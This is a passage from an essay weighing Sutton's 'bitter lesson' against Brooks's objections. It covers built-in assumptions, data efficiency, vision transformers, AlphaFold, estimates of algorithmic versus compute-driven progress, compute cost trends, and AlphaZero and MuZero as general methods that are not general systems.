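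Sutton had allowed for some design, including convolution. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that AI needs fancy algorithms, as long as they scale with computation. So he wants people to design how a system learns and leave what it learns to the system. Convolution doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is part of the learning method but also builds in a fact about pictures.

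A reader commenting on Brooks's post offers a better test, which is whether the encoded knowledge "constrains incorrect solutions but not correct solutions". A built-in assumption that rules out only incorrect solutions is safe, because it narrows the search and does no harm however much compute becomes available. An assumption that also rules out some correct solutions may still help for years, but it keeps the system from finding them.

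The reader added that it is not obvious how to find safe assumptions. Even convolution can cause errors, because many image networks average the features they detect over the whole picture and so can lose information about where something was. Position hardly matters when the task is to recognize a cat, but it does matter when a heart appears on the wrong side of an X-ray.

The dispute was also partly about goals. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), another reply from that month, argues that researchers had taken up chess because they believed a machine could master it only by thinking as people do. Knowledge of how people play was useful for that purpose, even if it turned out to be unnecessary for winning.

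### Learning from a handful of examples

Brooks's fourth objection is that people don't need massive data sets. A data set may have billions of examples of something that a person can learn from a few, so he concluded that something is missing.

Language models still learn from far more data than people do. *Headroom for AI development* considers Microsoft's Phi models, small language models trained on carefully chosen text to get more out of each token. One of them trained on 10 trillion tokens, which the essay puts at four orders of magnitude more than a person needs. By that estimate, a person needs about a billion. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel likewise equates training a typical language model with tens of thousands of years of human experience.

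Another of Brooks's readers argued for more built-in structure on the grounds that the brain had evolved for hundreds of millions of years before any child's first lesson. This also makes the comparison less fair, since a child does not start with random weights. A trained language model can pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its input, and that may be closer to how a child learns.

Even if the gap is as large as claimed, it proves only that a much more efficient way of learning exists. Designers might achieve that efficiency by building in facts about objects and grammar, as Brooks's argument suggests, or by finding a better general learning method, which would fit Sutton's view.

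### When there is enough data to do without assumptions

The machine learning researcher Max Welling, of the University of Amsterdam and the chip company Qualcomm, replied to Sutton in April 2019. He agreed that general methods win when data is plentiful, but thought Sutton gave too much credit to compute and too little to data. Welling had a stake in the question. According to TWIML AI, a podcast that interviewed him that year, his research included gauge-equivariant networks, which build in more symmetry than ordinary convolution does.

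His argument rests on the trade-off between bias and variance, a standard result in statistics. A model with few built-in assumptions can fit almost anything, so with little data it also fits chance patterns in its sample. The resulting error, called variance, shrinks as data grows. A model with strong assumptions has less variance, but if its assumptions are wrong, it has another error, called bias, that no amount of data removes.

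Suppose a flexible model's error is 1,000/n after n examples, and a rigid model's error is 2 + 100/n, where the 2 comes from a false assumption. With 100 examples, the rigid model has the lower error, 3 against 10. The errors are equal at 450 examples, and with 10,000 the flexible model's error is 0.1 against 2.01. If the assumption were true, the rigid model's error would be 100/n. That would always be lower than the flexible model's error, but the difference would soon become too small to matter.

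Sutton's claim that knowledge eventually inhibits progress fits the false assumption, while the true one merely stops being useful. *Bias is the Absence of Data* quotes a similar point from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, who said that most methods fail to help at scale because they are "extra training data in disguise".

Welling contrasted Go with driving. The rules of Go are a perfect simulator, so a program can generate as many games as its compute allows. A self-driving car keeps meeting rare situations that its data doesn't cover, and he expected models of how the world works to remain useful in those situations. On this view, compute can replace human knowledge only where it can also produce data, or where someone has already collected enough.

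### Pictures and proteins

In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested whether image networks need convolution. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and processes each patch using information from all the others. The network has to learn which patches are neighbors.

After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the vision transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks. After training on 303 million pictures, its largest version scored 88.6 percent on the ImageNet test, about level with the strongest convolutional network in the comparison. It beat another convolutional network, which scored 87.5 percent after training on the same pictures with about four times as much compute. *the bitter lesson six years on* concludes that "inductive priors can be bought with scale". Brooks was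 wrong to expect that this would take vastly more compute. It took over 200 times as many pictures instead, which is what Welling's argument would suggest.

But convolution turned out not to be a handicap. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion pictures, with as much compute as others had used for vision transformers, and got about the same accuracy. Convolution seems to be like the true assumption in the toy example, which stops helping but does no harm.

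The vision transformer still has some knowledge built into its design, since it applies the same weights to every patch. Other knowledge moved into the training, as Brooks would have predicted. When researchers at Facebook trained a vision transformer on ImageNet alone, they relied on cropping, recoloring and blending the pictures, and got their best results by also using a convolutional network as a teacher. Cropping relies on a person's knowledge that a cropped picture of a cat still shows a cat, so its label can stay the same. New designs mattered too. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) argues that long-run progress has generally come from new structures that can use more compute, and not from compute alone.

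AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, is a harder case. AlphaFold 2, which the company described in 2021, had a lot of knowledge about proteins built in. It compared each sequence with related ones from other species, because amino acids that touch tend to mutate together. It refined its estimates for each pair of amino acids by considering a third, since the distances between the three have to form a triangle. It also treated each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and its calculations guaranteed that turning the protein would not change the predicted shape.

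AlphaFold 3, from 2024, is simpler. It starts with randomly scattered atoms and removes the noise step by step until a structure appears. DeepMind dropped the rigid pieces and the guarantee about rotation, and trained the network on randomly rotated copies instead. It also gave the comparison of related sequences a smaller role. One reason for the changes was that AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, which don't fit well into a scheme made for amino acids. In this case built-in structure had limited generality, much as Sutton says.

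AlphaFold 3 still uses the triangles, though, and the simplification had drawbacks. Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, and in one test on drug-like molecules, 4.4 percent of the predictions had the wrong form, even though the input specified the right one. DeepMind penalized such errors when ranking the system's answers. Requiring the output to have the specified form excludes only wrong answers, so there was no reason to wait for the network to learn this rule.

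### Tables, time series and other structured data

The vision transformer is a general design that engineers still train on pictures. A more ambitious idea is to write other kinds of data as text and give them to a language model. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, time series, graphs (networks of linked points) and protein structures. It finds that language models are competitive in some settings, such as tables with few examples to learn from, but have not generally replaced specialized models.

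In the most telling experiment, researchers removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. The remaining systems were far smaller and trained and ran up to a thousand times faster, yet they forecast as well or better. In another experiment, researchers changed only the wording that described a graph, and the model's accuracy shifted by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. If the model had captured the graph's structure, the wording should not have affected its accuracy so much. A third group found that some good results on tables might come from memorized test data.

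Those three experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and language models have improved a lot since. The papers were also chosen by a single author. But Rezaee points to a pattern that is harder to attribute to weak models. Researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry each tried representations based on text or sequences, found them insufficient, and separately added a component for structure.

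This counts against text as a universal format, but not against general methods. TabPFN, one of the strongest systems for tables, contains no language model and has little structure specific to any one problem. It was pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables, and with light adaptation the same network can forecast time series. Most of its knowledge about tables came from training, though Brooks could still answer that people wrote the program that made the artificial tables.

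A language model can also write code that runs a specialized model. Rezaee classifies this as orchestration, because the specialized model still does the calculation. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants the forecast, and one system can cover many tasks this way without being good at each of them itself.

### Prompts and workflows

People also add their knowledge to AI systems after training. When language models were unreliable at long tasks, users wrote templates that led them through a job step by step, and companies built software to supply the right documents at the right moment. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that newer models plan the steps and look for the information themselves. Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that organizing many AI agents would still take careful human design, like building a company, but says he was wrong. In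 September 2026, OpenAI used thousands of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. People set up a few groups of agents and redirected them once. The agents organized the rest of the work themselves, exchanging about 2.7 million messages over 88 hours.

Zmiev (2026) goes further in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, arguing that such workflows now make models perform worse. One cited test compared 26 testing instructions and some popular ready-made sets on agents writing a compression program. Agents with no extra instructions did well above average, and the popular sets did badly. These are a few small tests selected by a blogger, but they fit what Mollick describes. A fixed sequence of steps keeps the model from using better ones, which does more harm as the model gets better at finding them.

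Compute explains only part of this. AI companies trained the newer models to plan and use tools in practice environments that people had built. These environments probably contain some of the knowledge that was in the old templates.

There is also a recent counterexample. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, argue that human guidance becomes more valuable when feedback is slow. A million rounds of feedback take 12 days at one second each, but 114 years at an hour each. If a system can check M candidates in the time available, and each has a probability p of being good enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is

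P = 1 − (1 − p)^M.

If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 1,000 checks have about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one success. Expert guidance that raises the chance per check to 1 in 100 makes a success nearly certain. So does running 100 times as many checks, which is how compute can replace knowledge. But if each check takes ten minutes and they run one at a time, 1,000 checks take a week and 100,000 take almost two years.

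Rozanov and colleagues tested this on code for graphics chips, where each check takes minutes. Their search followed the order a programmer would, first getting the code to run, then making it correct, and only then making it fast. This outperformed existing methods across several model sizes. The stages are safe in the sense of Brooks's reader, because code that does not run cannot be fast and correct. But the team did not test delays of days or weeks, and a later model might well find the same stages without being given them.

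### Are language models a case of the bitter lesson?

A language model's design contains hardly any linguistics. It learns by predicting the next token, and it keeps improving with more compute. It looks like the purest success of general methods so far, although it learns from text that people wrote.

In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton granted that language models use massive computation but said that they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience, by acting and seeing what happens, to overtake them because the internet is finite and experience is not. Language models would then be surpassed as hand-written rules were in chess. He later told Sequoia Capital that language models were both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, since text allowed enormous scaling at first but will eventually hold them back.

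Companies hope to get past this limit with synthetic data, which is training material generated by programs. Sutton called that "a big mistake". Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of Oak Lab, explained that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. When the interviewer asked whether the loss could decide that, Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on vacation. The question is fair, but it is a weaker objection if agents can increasingly do the engineers' work.

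How to interpret Sutton's essay depends on whose knowledge counts. Anna Rogers, in ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, notes that Sutton wrote about what researchers know of their field, which leaves out the knowledge of everyone who wrote the training text. A program can generate its own data in chess and Go, but language models need text that somebody has written. Rogers argues that scaling has therefore increased dependence on handcrafted knowledge. Developers now choose training text by how much it raises scores on selected benchmarks, which Rogers compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of language rules by hand.

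Human knowledge was a bottleneck in Sutton's examples because experts' time was scarce and compute was not, and I think recognizing this mostly resolves the disagreement about classification. Internet text already existed, and developers could collect more of it whenever they had more compute, so for some years it was effectively abundant. It becomes a bottleneck when they run out of good text or have to pay experts to write more.

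Whether human text counts as built-in knowledge in Sutton's sense hardly matters for the argument that AI is only narrow. If human text and more compute together produce abilities that nobody could design, then the claim that more of the same would not help was false. The source of the knowledge does matter, however, for how far the approach can go.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel replies to Sutton that human data may be a necessary stage. He borrows Sutskever's comparison of training text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were needed to get from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. He adds that AlphaGo was superhuman despite learning from human games, and that at sufficient scale human data may be unhelpful rather than harmful. The strong results of AlphaGo Master, which also started from human games, support his view.

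His best argument is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that already succeeds sometimes. Early success is unusually easy in Go, because one player wins even if both move at random, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first games. A program that prints random tokens will practically never prove a theorem, since with 50,000 tokens to choose from, its chance of producing a particular 100-token proof is about 1 in 10^470. A model trained on a lot of mathematics might succeed once in a hundred attempts, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to strengthen.

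Sutton would answer that animals don't wait for a rare final reward. An infant moves its hands, sees what happens, and is constantly testing its predictions. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel concedes that animals learn far more from their experience than a language model learns from one reward at the end of a long attempt. So learning without human text may not need astronomical luck, but nobody has yet built a system that learns this way and has anything like the range of a language model.

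### What evidence would decide it

Patel and Sutton disagree less about the distant future than the interview suggests. Patel thinks a method that starts from nothing will probably outperform every system that started from human knowledge. They disagree about whether systems that start from text can reach general intelligence first, or whether starting from text will prevent that.

Researchers could test this by training copies of a system on no human text, a little, or a great deal, and then giving them all the same amount of learning from experience. Sutton should expect the copy with the most text to lead the copy with none at first, then fall behind as experience grows. Patel should expect the lead to last long enough to be useful. Rogers holds that dependence on people is unavoidable where the system has to model human knowledge itself, so in those fields the lead should persist. The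 tests would have to include tasks where an experiment or a proof checker determines the right answer, since testing for agreement with people would favor the copies trained on more text.

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already trained on ordinary text, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek used some human-selected examples to fix that in the version it recommended. Worked solutions were evidently not essential for this skill, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the ordinary text was.

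A second test, suggested by Javed's vacation, is whether a system keeps improving after people stop supplying text, labels and practice tasks. A third would be to train a model only on text from before 1900 and see whether it can arrive at relativity. Patel, setting out Sutton's case, wrote that such a model could not, because it would rely on the concepts of the people it had learned from.

The Navier–Stokes result counts against the strongest form of that claim, since models that began with human text did what no person had managed. Sutton had already told Patel that mathematics is different because a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions by computation, whereas the empirical world "has to be learned". If he is right, laboratory science and robotics are better tests of the claim, because a system there has to wait for physical results to check its ideas.

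## How much progress came from computing power

Sutton wrote that leveraging computation is the only thing that matters in the long run. Taken literally, this is false, since somebody had to think of alpha-beta search and convolution. But researchers can try to measure how much of a field's improvement comes from more compute and how much from better ideas.

### Five fields and a straight line

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered records of performance and compute in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field they fitted a straight line,

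performance = a + b · log₁₀(compute).

The slope, b, is the gain in performance that goes with ten times as much compute. R² is the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every program lies exactly on the line and 0 if compute doesn't help predict performance.

| Field | Gain with ten times the compute | R² | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 0.88 | 31 |
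| Go | 246 Elo points | 0.49 | 104 |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 0.73 to 0.94 | 18 to 22 per forecast |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 0.87 | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 0.85 | 33 |

The chess data run from a 1957 program to one from 2019. A typical program's rating was about 180 Elo points off the line relating strength to compute. The slope for Go is almost the same, but a typical program was nearly 400 points off the line. Go programs with similar compute therefore differed much more in strength. One reason is probably Monte Carlo tree search, which was introduced in 2006 and made Go programs much better.

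At these slopes, steady gains need exponentially more compute. A chess program that gains 242 Elo points from each tenfold increase in compute needs about 14,000 times as much compute to gain 1,000 points, and must multiply its compute by 14,000 again to gain the next 1,000.

The last two rows of the table are less reliable. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding allowed an estimate of compute. The oil result covers a single company because the researchers dropped three others for lack of good data. They also adjusted for the easy wells already being gone.

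Thompson and colleagues conclude that compute explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in these fields. These percentages are R² values, which measure how closely improvement tracked compute, not how much of it compute caused. Computers and chess programs both got better nearly every year, so a program with more compute usually had better code too. If chess programs had gained 20 Elo points a year from faster machines and another 20 from better ideas, R² would still be close to 100 percent, even though faster machines would have caused only half the gain.

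Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields have tested the effect of compute directly, for instance by giving a weather model twice as long to run. They add that owners would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that didn't help. This is good evidence that compute improves performance, but not that it accounts for 88 percent of the progress in chess. They also cite a contrary finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 processor would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more compute. An important qualification to their conclusion is that compute's share includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

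### Keeping the hardware fixed

Running programs from different years on the same machine helps separate progress in algorithms from progress in hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected such comparisons, along with rougher evidence, on logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, industrial optimization and machine learning. For example, on equal hardware, the best chess program of 2006 rated about 200 points below a later version of itself.

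Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Grace estimated that roughly half of this came from hardware. Go programs had improved by about one stone (an extra move at the start for the weaker player) a year for three decades, again with about half from hardware. Across the areas studied, gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, or between a third and a half of the total.

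Grace calls the chess estimates very noisy. For example, a Swedish rating list recorded several years' worth of progress in a single jump at the end of 2008, after its organizers switched to much faster computers just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace also warns that people tend to report on problems where algorithms are improving quickly, so the figures for algorithmic progress may be too high.

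Hardware accounts for 88 percent of the progress in chess by one method and about half by another. I put more weight on the second figure, which is Grace's, because it comes partly from varying one factor at a time.

### Effective compute

Suppose a new training method reaches the same loss as an old one with a third of the compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP using the new method then matches one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the old one. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, which here is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In image recognition, researchers found that by 2019 a network could match the 2012 ImageNet winner with 44 times less training compute, so for this task the same actual compute gave 44 times as much effective compute in 2019 as in 2012.

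Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how quickly algorithms for language models improved from 2012 to 2023. Using data from 231 models, they fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of data it trained on, and its date, which stands in for the quality of algorithms. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is faster than Moore's law, but they concluded that growth in compute contributed even more to progress than better algorithms did.

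Using the date this way treats everyone's algorithms as equally good at any given time. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that companies decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, the formula will attribute to compute some of the progress that came from better methods.

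Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, later conceded in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. His best guess had meanwhile risen to a tenfold efficiency gain each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. That guess also covers the training that models now get after they have learned to predict text. With an interval this wide, a precise split between compute and ideas doesn't deserve much weight.

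### An advantage that grows with scale

Calculations of effective compute assume that a new method that saves two thirds of the compute on a small model saves two thirds on a huge one too. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the trend that Ho and colleagues found, which adds up to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. It was hard to see which inventions could have produced it.

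Gundlach and colleagues first trained a small language model with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. The most useful component, a change in how the network rescales the numbers passing through it, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, and a newer way of encoding the order of words reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older type of network described below, predicts a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9. Removing one part from a system built around it makes that part look more valuable than it was. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

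Their second experiment compared how much compute two kinds of network needed to reach the same result. The LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a standard choice for language before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The team trained both at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers.

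Some loss will remain however good a model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The team estimated this minimum at 1.9 and measured how far each model's loss was above it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the minimum, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

The gap grows because the two networks improve at different rates. On the team's fitted curves, halving the distance to the floor takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 18. But a transformer with its 2017 components improved at nearly the same rate as a modern one, so the later components seem to help about equally at every scale.

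Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the compute of 2023 models, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They estimate that, at that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and a better division of compute between larger models and more data, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022, gave a 3.7-fold gain. Both gains depend on scale. Everything else gave a 2.6-fold gain. The total is about 3,360-fold, and these two gains make up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all this progress may give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

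The measurements at small scale are fairly convincing, but the figure of 3,360 is much less certain. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extends a curve by five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two rates of improvement were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve fixed to the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Few people have studied how to train LSTMs at scale, and better settings might narrow the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from models' test scores, could not check the result because its starting models did not cover a wide enough range of compute.

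The team also left out improvements in training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching to newer text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching to newer designs helped only as much as using 3.7 times. These were small models, which may benefit more from carefully selected text than large ones do, and Patel and Han scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Still, the result supports the complaint that Sutton gave data too little credit. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that the designs hardly mattered. Many of them kept training from breaking down as models and computer clusters grew, so their main value was in making large amounts of compute usable.

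### Why the credit can't be divided

Suppose a field has an old method and a new one, and the new one helps only with a large budget. The scores on some test are:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 20 |
| New method | 10 | 50 |

Suppose the field moves from an old method on a small computing budget to a new method on a large one and gains 40 points. If we add the compute first, it brings 10 points and the new method then brings 30. If we add the new method first, it brings nothing and the compute then brings all 40. Both orders are valid. Thirty of the points require both changes, so we can't credit them to either one alone, just as we can't credit a rectangle's area to its length or width alone. We could average the two orders, which gives 25 points to compute and 15 to the method. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and some studies of AI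 progress use it, but it is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't show what would have happened without one of the two changes.

Rates of progress also depend on the baseline. Imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same trick, which doubles their efficiency at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency advantage of these models grows by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all compared with transformers that lack the trick. The algorithm doesn't change after the first model, so the apparent progress comes from using more computing power.

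These estimates count against Sutton's slogan but support much of his reasoning. They imply that compute alone would have produced far less progress, since an LSTM would have needed over 3,000 times as much compute to match the methods of 2023. But the transformer is the kind of method Sutton told researchers to look for. It is general, and its advantage over the LSTM is that it gains more from each doubling of compute.

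Sutton's critics are right that people had to invent the transformer. Ng had said in 2015 that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and the transformer, a very different one, appeared two years later. But engineers could reuse it for many tasks, as they had convolution, and most of its value came from the compute that companies later applied to it. In a small test in 2017, it would have looked like little more than a useful improvement. Gundlach and colleagues infer that researchers without much compute may fail to recognize the most important ideas.

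If training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has recently, a factor of 3,360 takes about five years. At that rate, relying on LSTMs instead of the transformer would have delayed the language models of 2023 until about 2028, a short delay compared with the decades or centuries that skeptics expected. The real delay might have been much longer, though. An LSTM has to process each text in order, which makes it hard to spread the work over thousands of chips, and companies might not have paid for such inefficient models.

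### Does compute keep getting cheaper?

Sutton attributed the bitter lesson to the falling cost of computation, an explanation Brooks challenged in his 2019 reply. Brooks wrote that Moore's law was slowing, and that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip going from one year to twenty. Energy use was also a problem. For decades, smaller transistors had used proportionately less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling, but this broke down around 2006, so faster machines now needed more electricity. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Special-purpose chips could save power, but Brooks expected each to suit only one kind of network, so new problems would need new hardware. Training was also becoming too expensive for universities and adding to carbon emissions. He wanted researchers to judge a method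 by all the resources it required, including human ingenuity and energy.

The slowdown has been much milder than the twenty-year figure suggests, at least in performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Specialized chips have been less of a problem than Brooks feared, partly because general methods became dominant. When similar networks handle text, pictures and computer code, a chip designed for those networks is useful for all three.

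But cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would give a factor of 1.4. Most of the difference comes from higher spending, as the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by a 1.49-fold yearly increase in computation per dollar gives about 5.2, close to the observed growth. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase and higher spending for the rest.

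Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the fields Thompson and colleagues studied, where owners increased their compute faster than hardware improved. The cost of chess machines peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov, then fell because nobody needed to spend that much once the champion had lost. The cost of Go systems peaked with AlphaGo. Such spending can stop, since it depends on what people hope to gain from it.

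Brooks was right about the expense. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. The largest data centers are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for 50 million human brains by Brooks's figure of 20 watts each.

There are several reasons to doubt that fivefold growth can last:

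- Training runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends the leading companies reach that limit around 2027.
- A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build.
- The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading companies can grow faster than this only by taking a larger share of the world's supply.

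Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how long leading labs can keep increasing their compute faster than the world's supply grows. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year. That investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubled annually, it would be $16 trillion in 2031, roughly 15 percent of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI made the economy grow dramatically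 faster.

Progress could continue even if companies kept their spending constant, because they would still add chips every year and the chips would still improve. But ideas that help only at large scale would contribute less, so a slowdown in compute would probably slow measured algorithmic progress too. Gains from better data may depend less on scale. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho noted that AI systems had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the most likely reason.

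## A general method is not yet a general system

The bitter lesson is about which way of building a system works best at a given task, while the narrowness argument is about how many tasks the finished system can do. Someone can therefore accept everything Sutton wrote and still expect every future AI system to be narrow. A general method is a procedure that people can apply to many problems, whereas a general system does many tasks itself, with one set of weights. DeepMind's AlphaZero was a general method but not a general system.

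### AlphaZero: one procedure, three networks

AlphaZero extended the self-play method of AlphaGo Zero from Go to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A search improves on the network's proposed moves, and the network learns from the search. To choose a move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the predicted result to the running average of every move along the line. The program then plays a move, favoring those the simulations tried most often.

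The program needs a rule for choosing which line to follow. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, write it out for AlphaZero's successor, MuZero. At each position, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network assigns it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have tried any move from this position, and c is about 1.25. Suppose that after 100 simulations, move A has averaged 0.55 over 80 tries and has a probability of 0.5, while move B has averaged 0.40 over 4 tries and has a probability of 0.2. A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.90, so the search tries B next. B's bonus shrinks with each try, so if B keeps averaging 0.40, the search returns to A after about seven more tries.

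This rule doesn't refer to pawns or stones, so it works for any game of this kind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training and the leading shogi program, Elmo, after less than two. Each run used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate practice games. In 100-game matches, the fully trained AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses.

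Making the method more general meant removing some knowledge of Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetries of the Go board, but chess lacks them because pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero did not use them. It still won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

| Part of AlphaZero | Same for chess, shogi and Go? |
|---|---|
| Search procedure and training loss | Yes |
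| Network design | Yes |
| Settings | Yes, except the amount of random exploration |
| Rules of the game | No |
| Encoding of positions and moves | No |
| Practice games | No |
| Trained weights | No |

The last row matters most for the narrowness argument. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. A chess network takes an 8 by 8 board as input and outputs chess moves, so it cannot even represent most moves on a 19 by 19 Go board.

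### MuZero: sixty games

AlphaZero needed the rules of a game to work out what position each move would lead to. MuZero learns to predict the consequences instead, using three functions that its designers trained together:

s = h(o), (r, s′) = g(s, a), (p, v) = f(s).

The first function turns what the system observes, o, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers, s. The second, g, takes s and an imagined action, a, and predicts the immediate reward, r, and the next list, s′. The third predicts good moves, p, and the eventual outcome, v. By applying g repeatedly, the program can search several moves ahead without a simulator. The numbers in s don't have to describe the board in any way a person would recognize, as long as they lead to accurate predictions.

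Schrittwieser and colleagues applied this method to chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari video games. It matched AlphaZero at the board games. On a scale where random play is 0 percent and a human tester's play is 100 percent, MuZero's median score across the Atari games was 2,041 percent.

Despite that median, MuZero failed completely at some games. It did better than the human tester at 51 games and worse at six. It scored about 243,000 points at *Ms. Pac-Man*, compared with the tester's 7,000, but none at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the tester scored about 4,750. So even the method was not general enough for every Atari game. Each of the sixty games also required its own network, trained in a separate run that used 40 chips for Atari games.

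### Ord's point and Sutton's reply

In the 2025 interview, Patel told Sutton of the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero was "a general framework for training specialized intelligences", not a general intelligence. Ord wondered whether reinforcement learning could teach a network only one thing at a time because rewards carry so little information, or whether this was just how DeepMind had set MuZero up.

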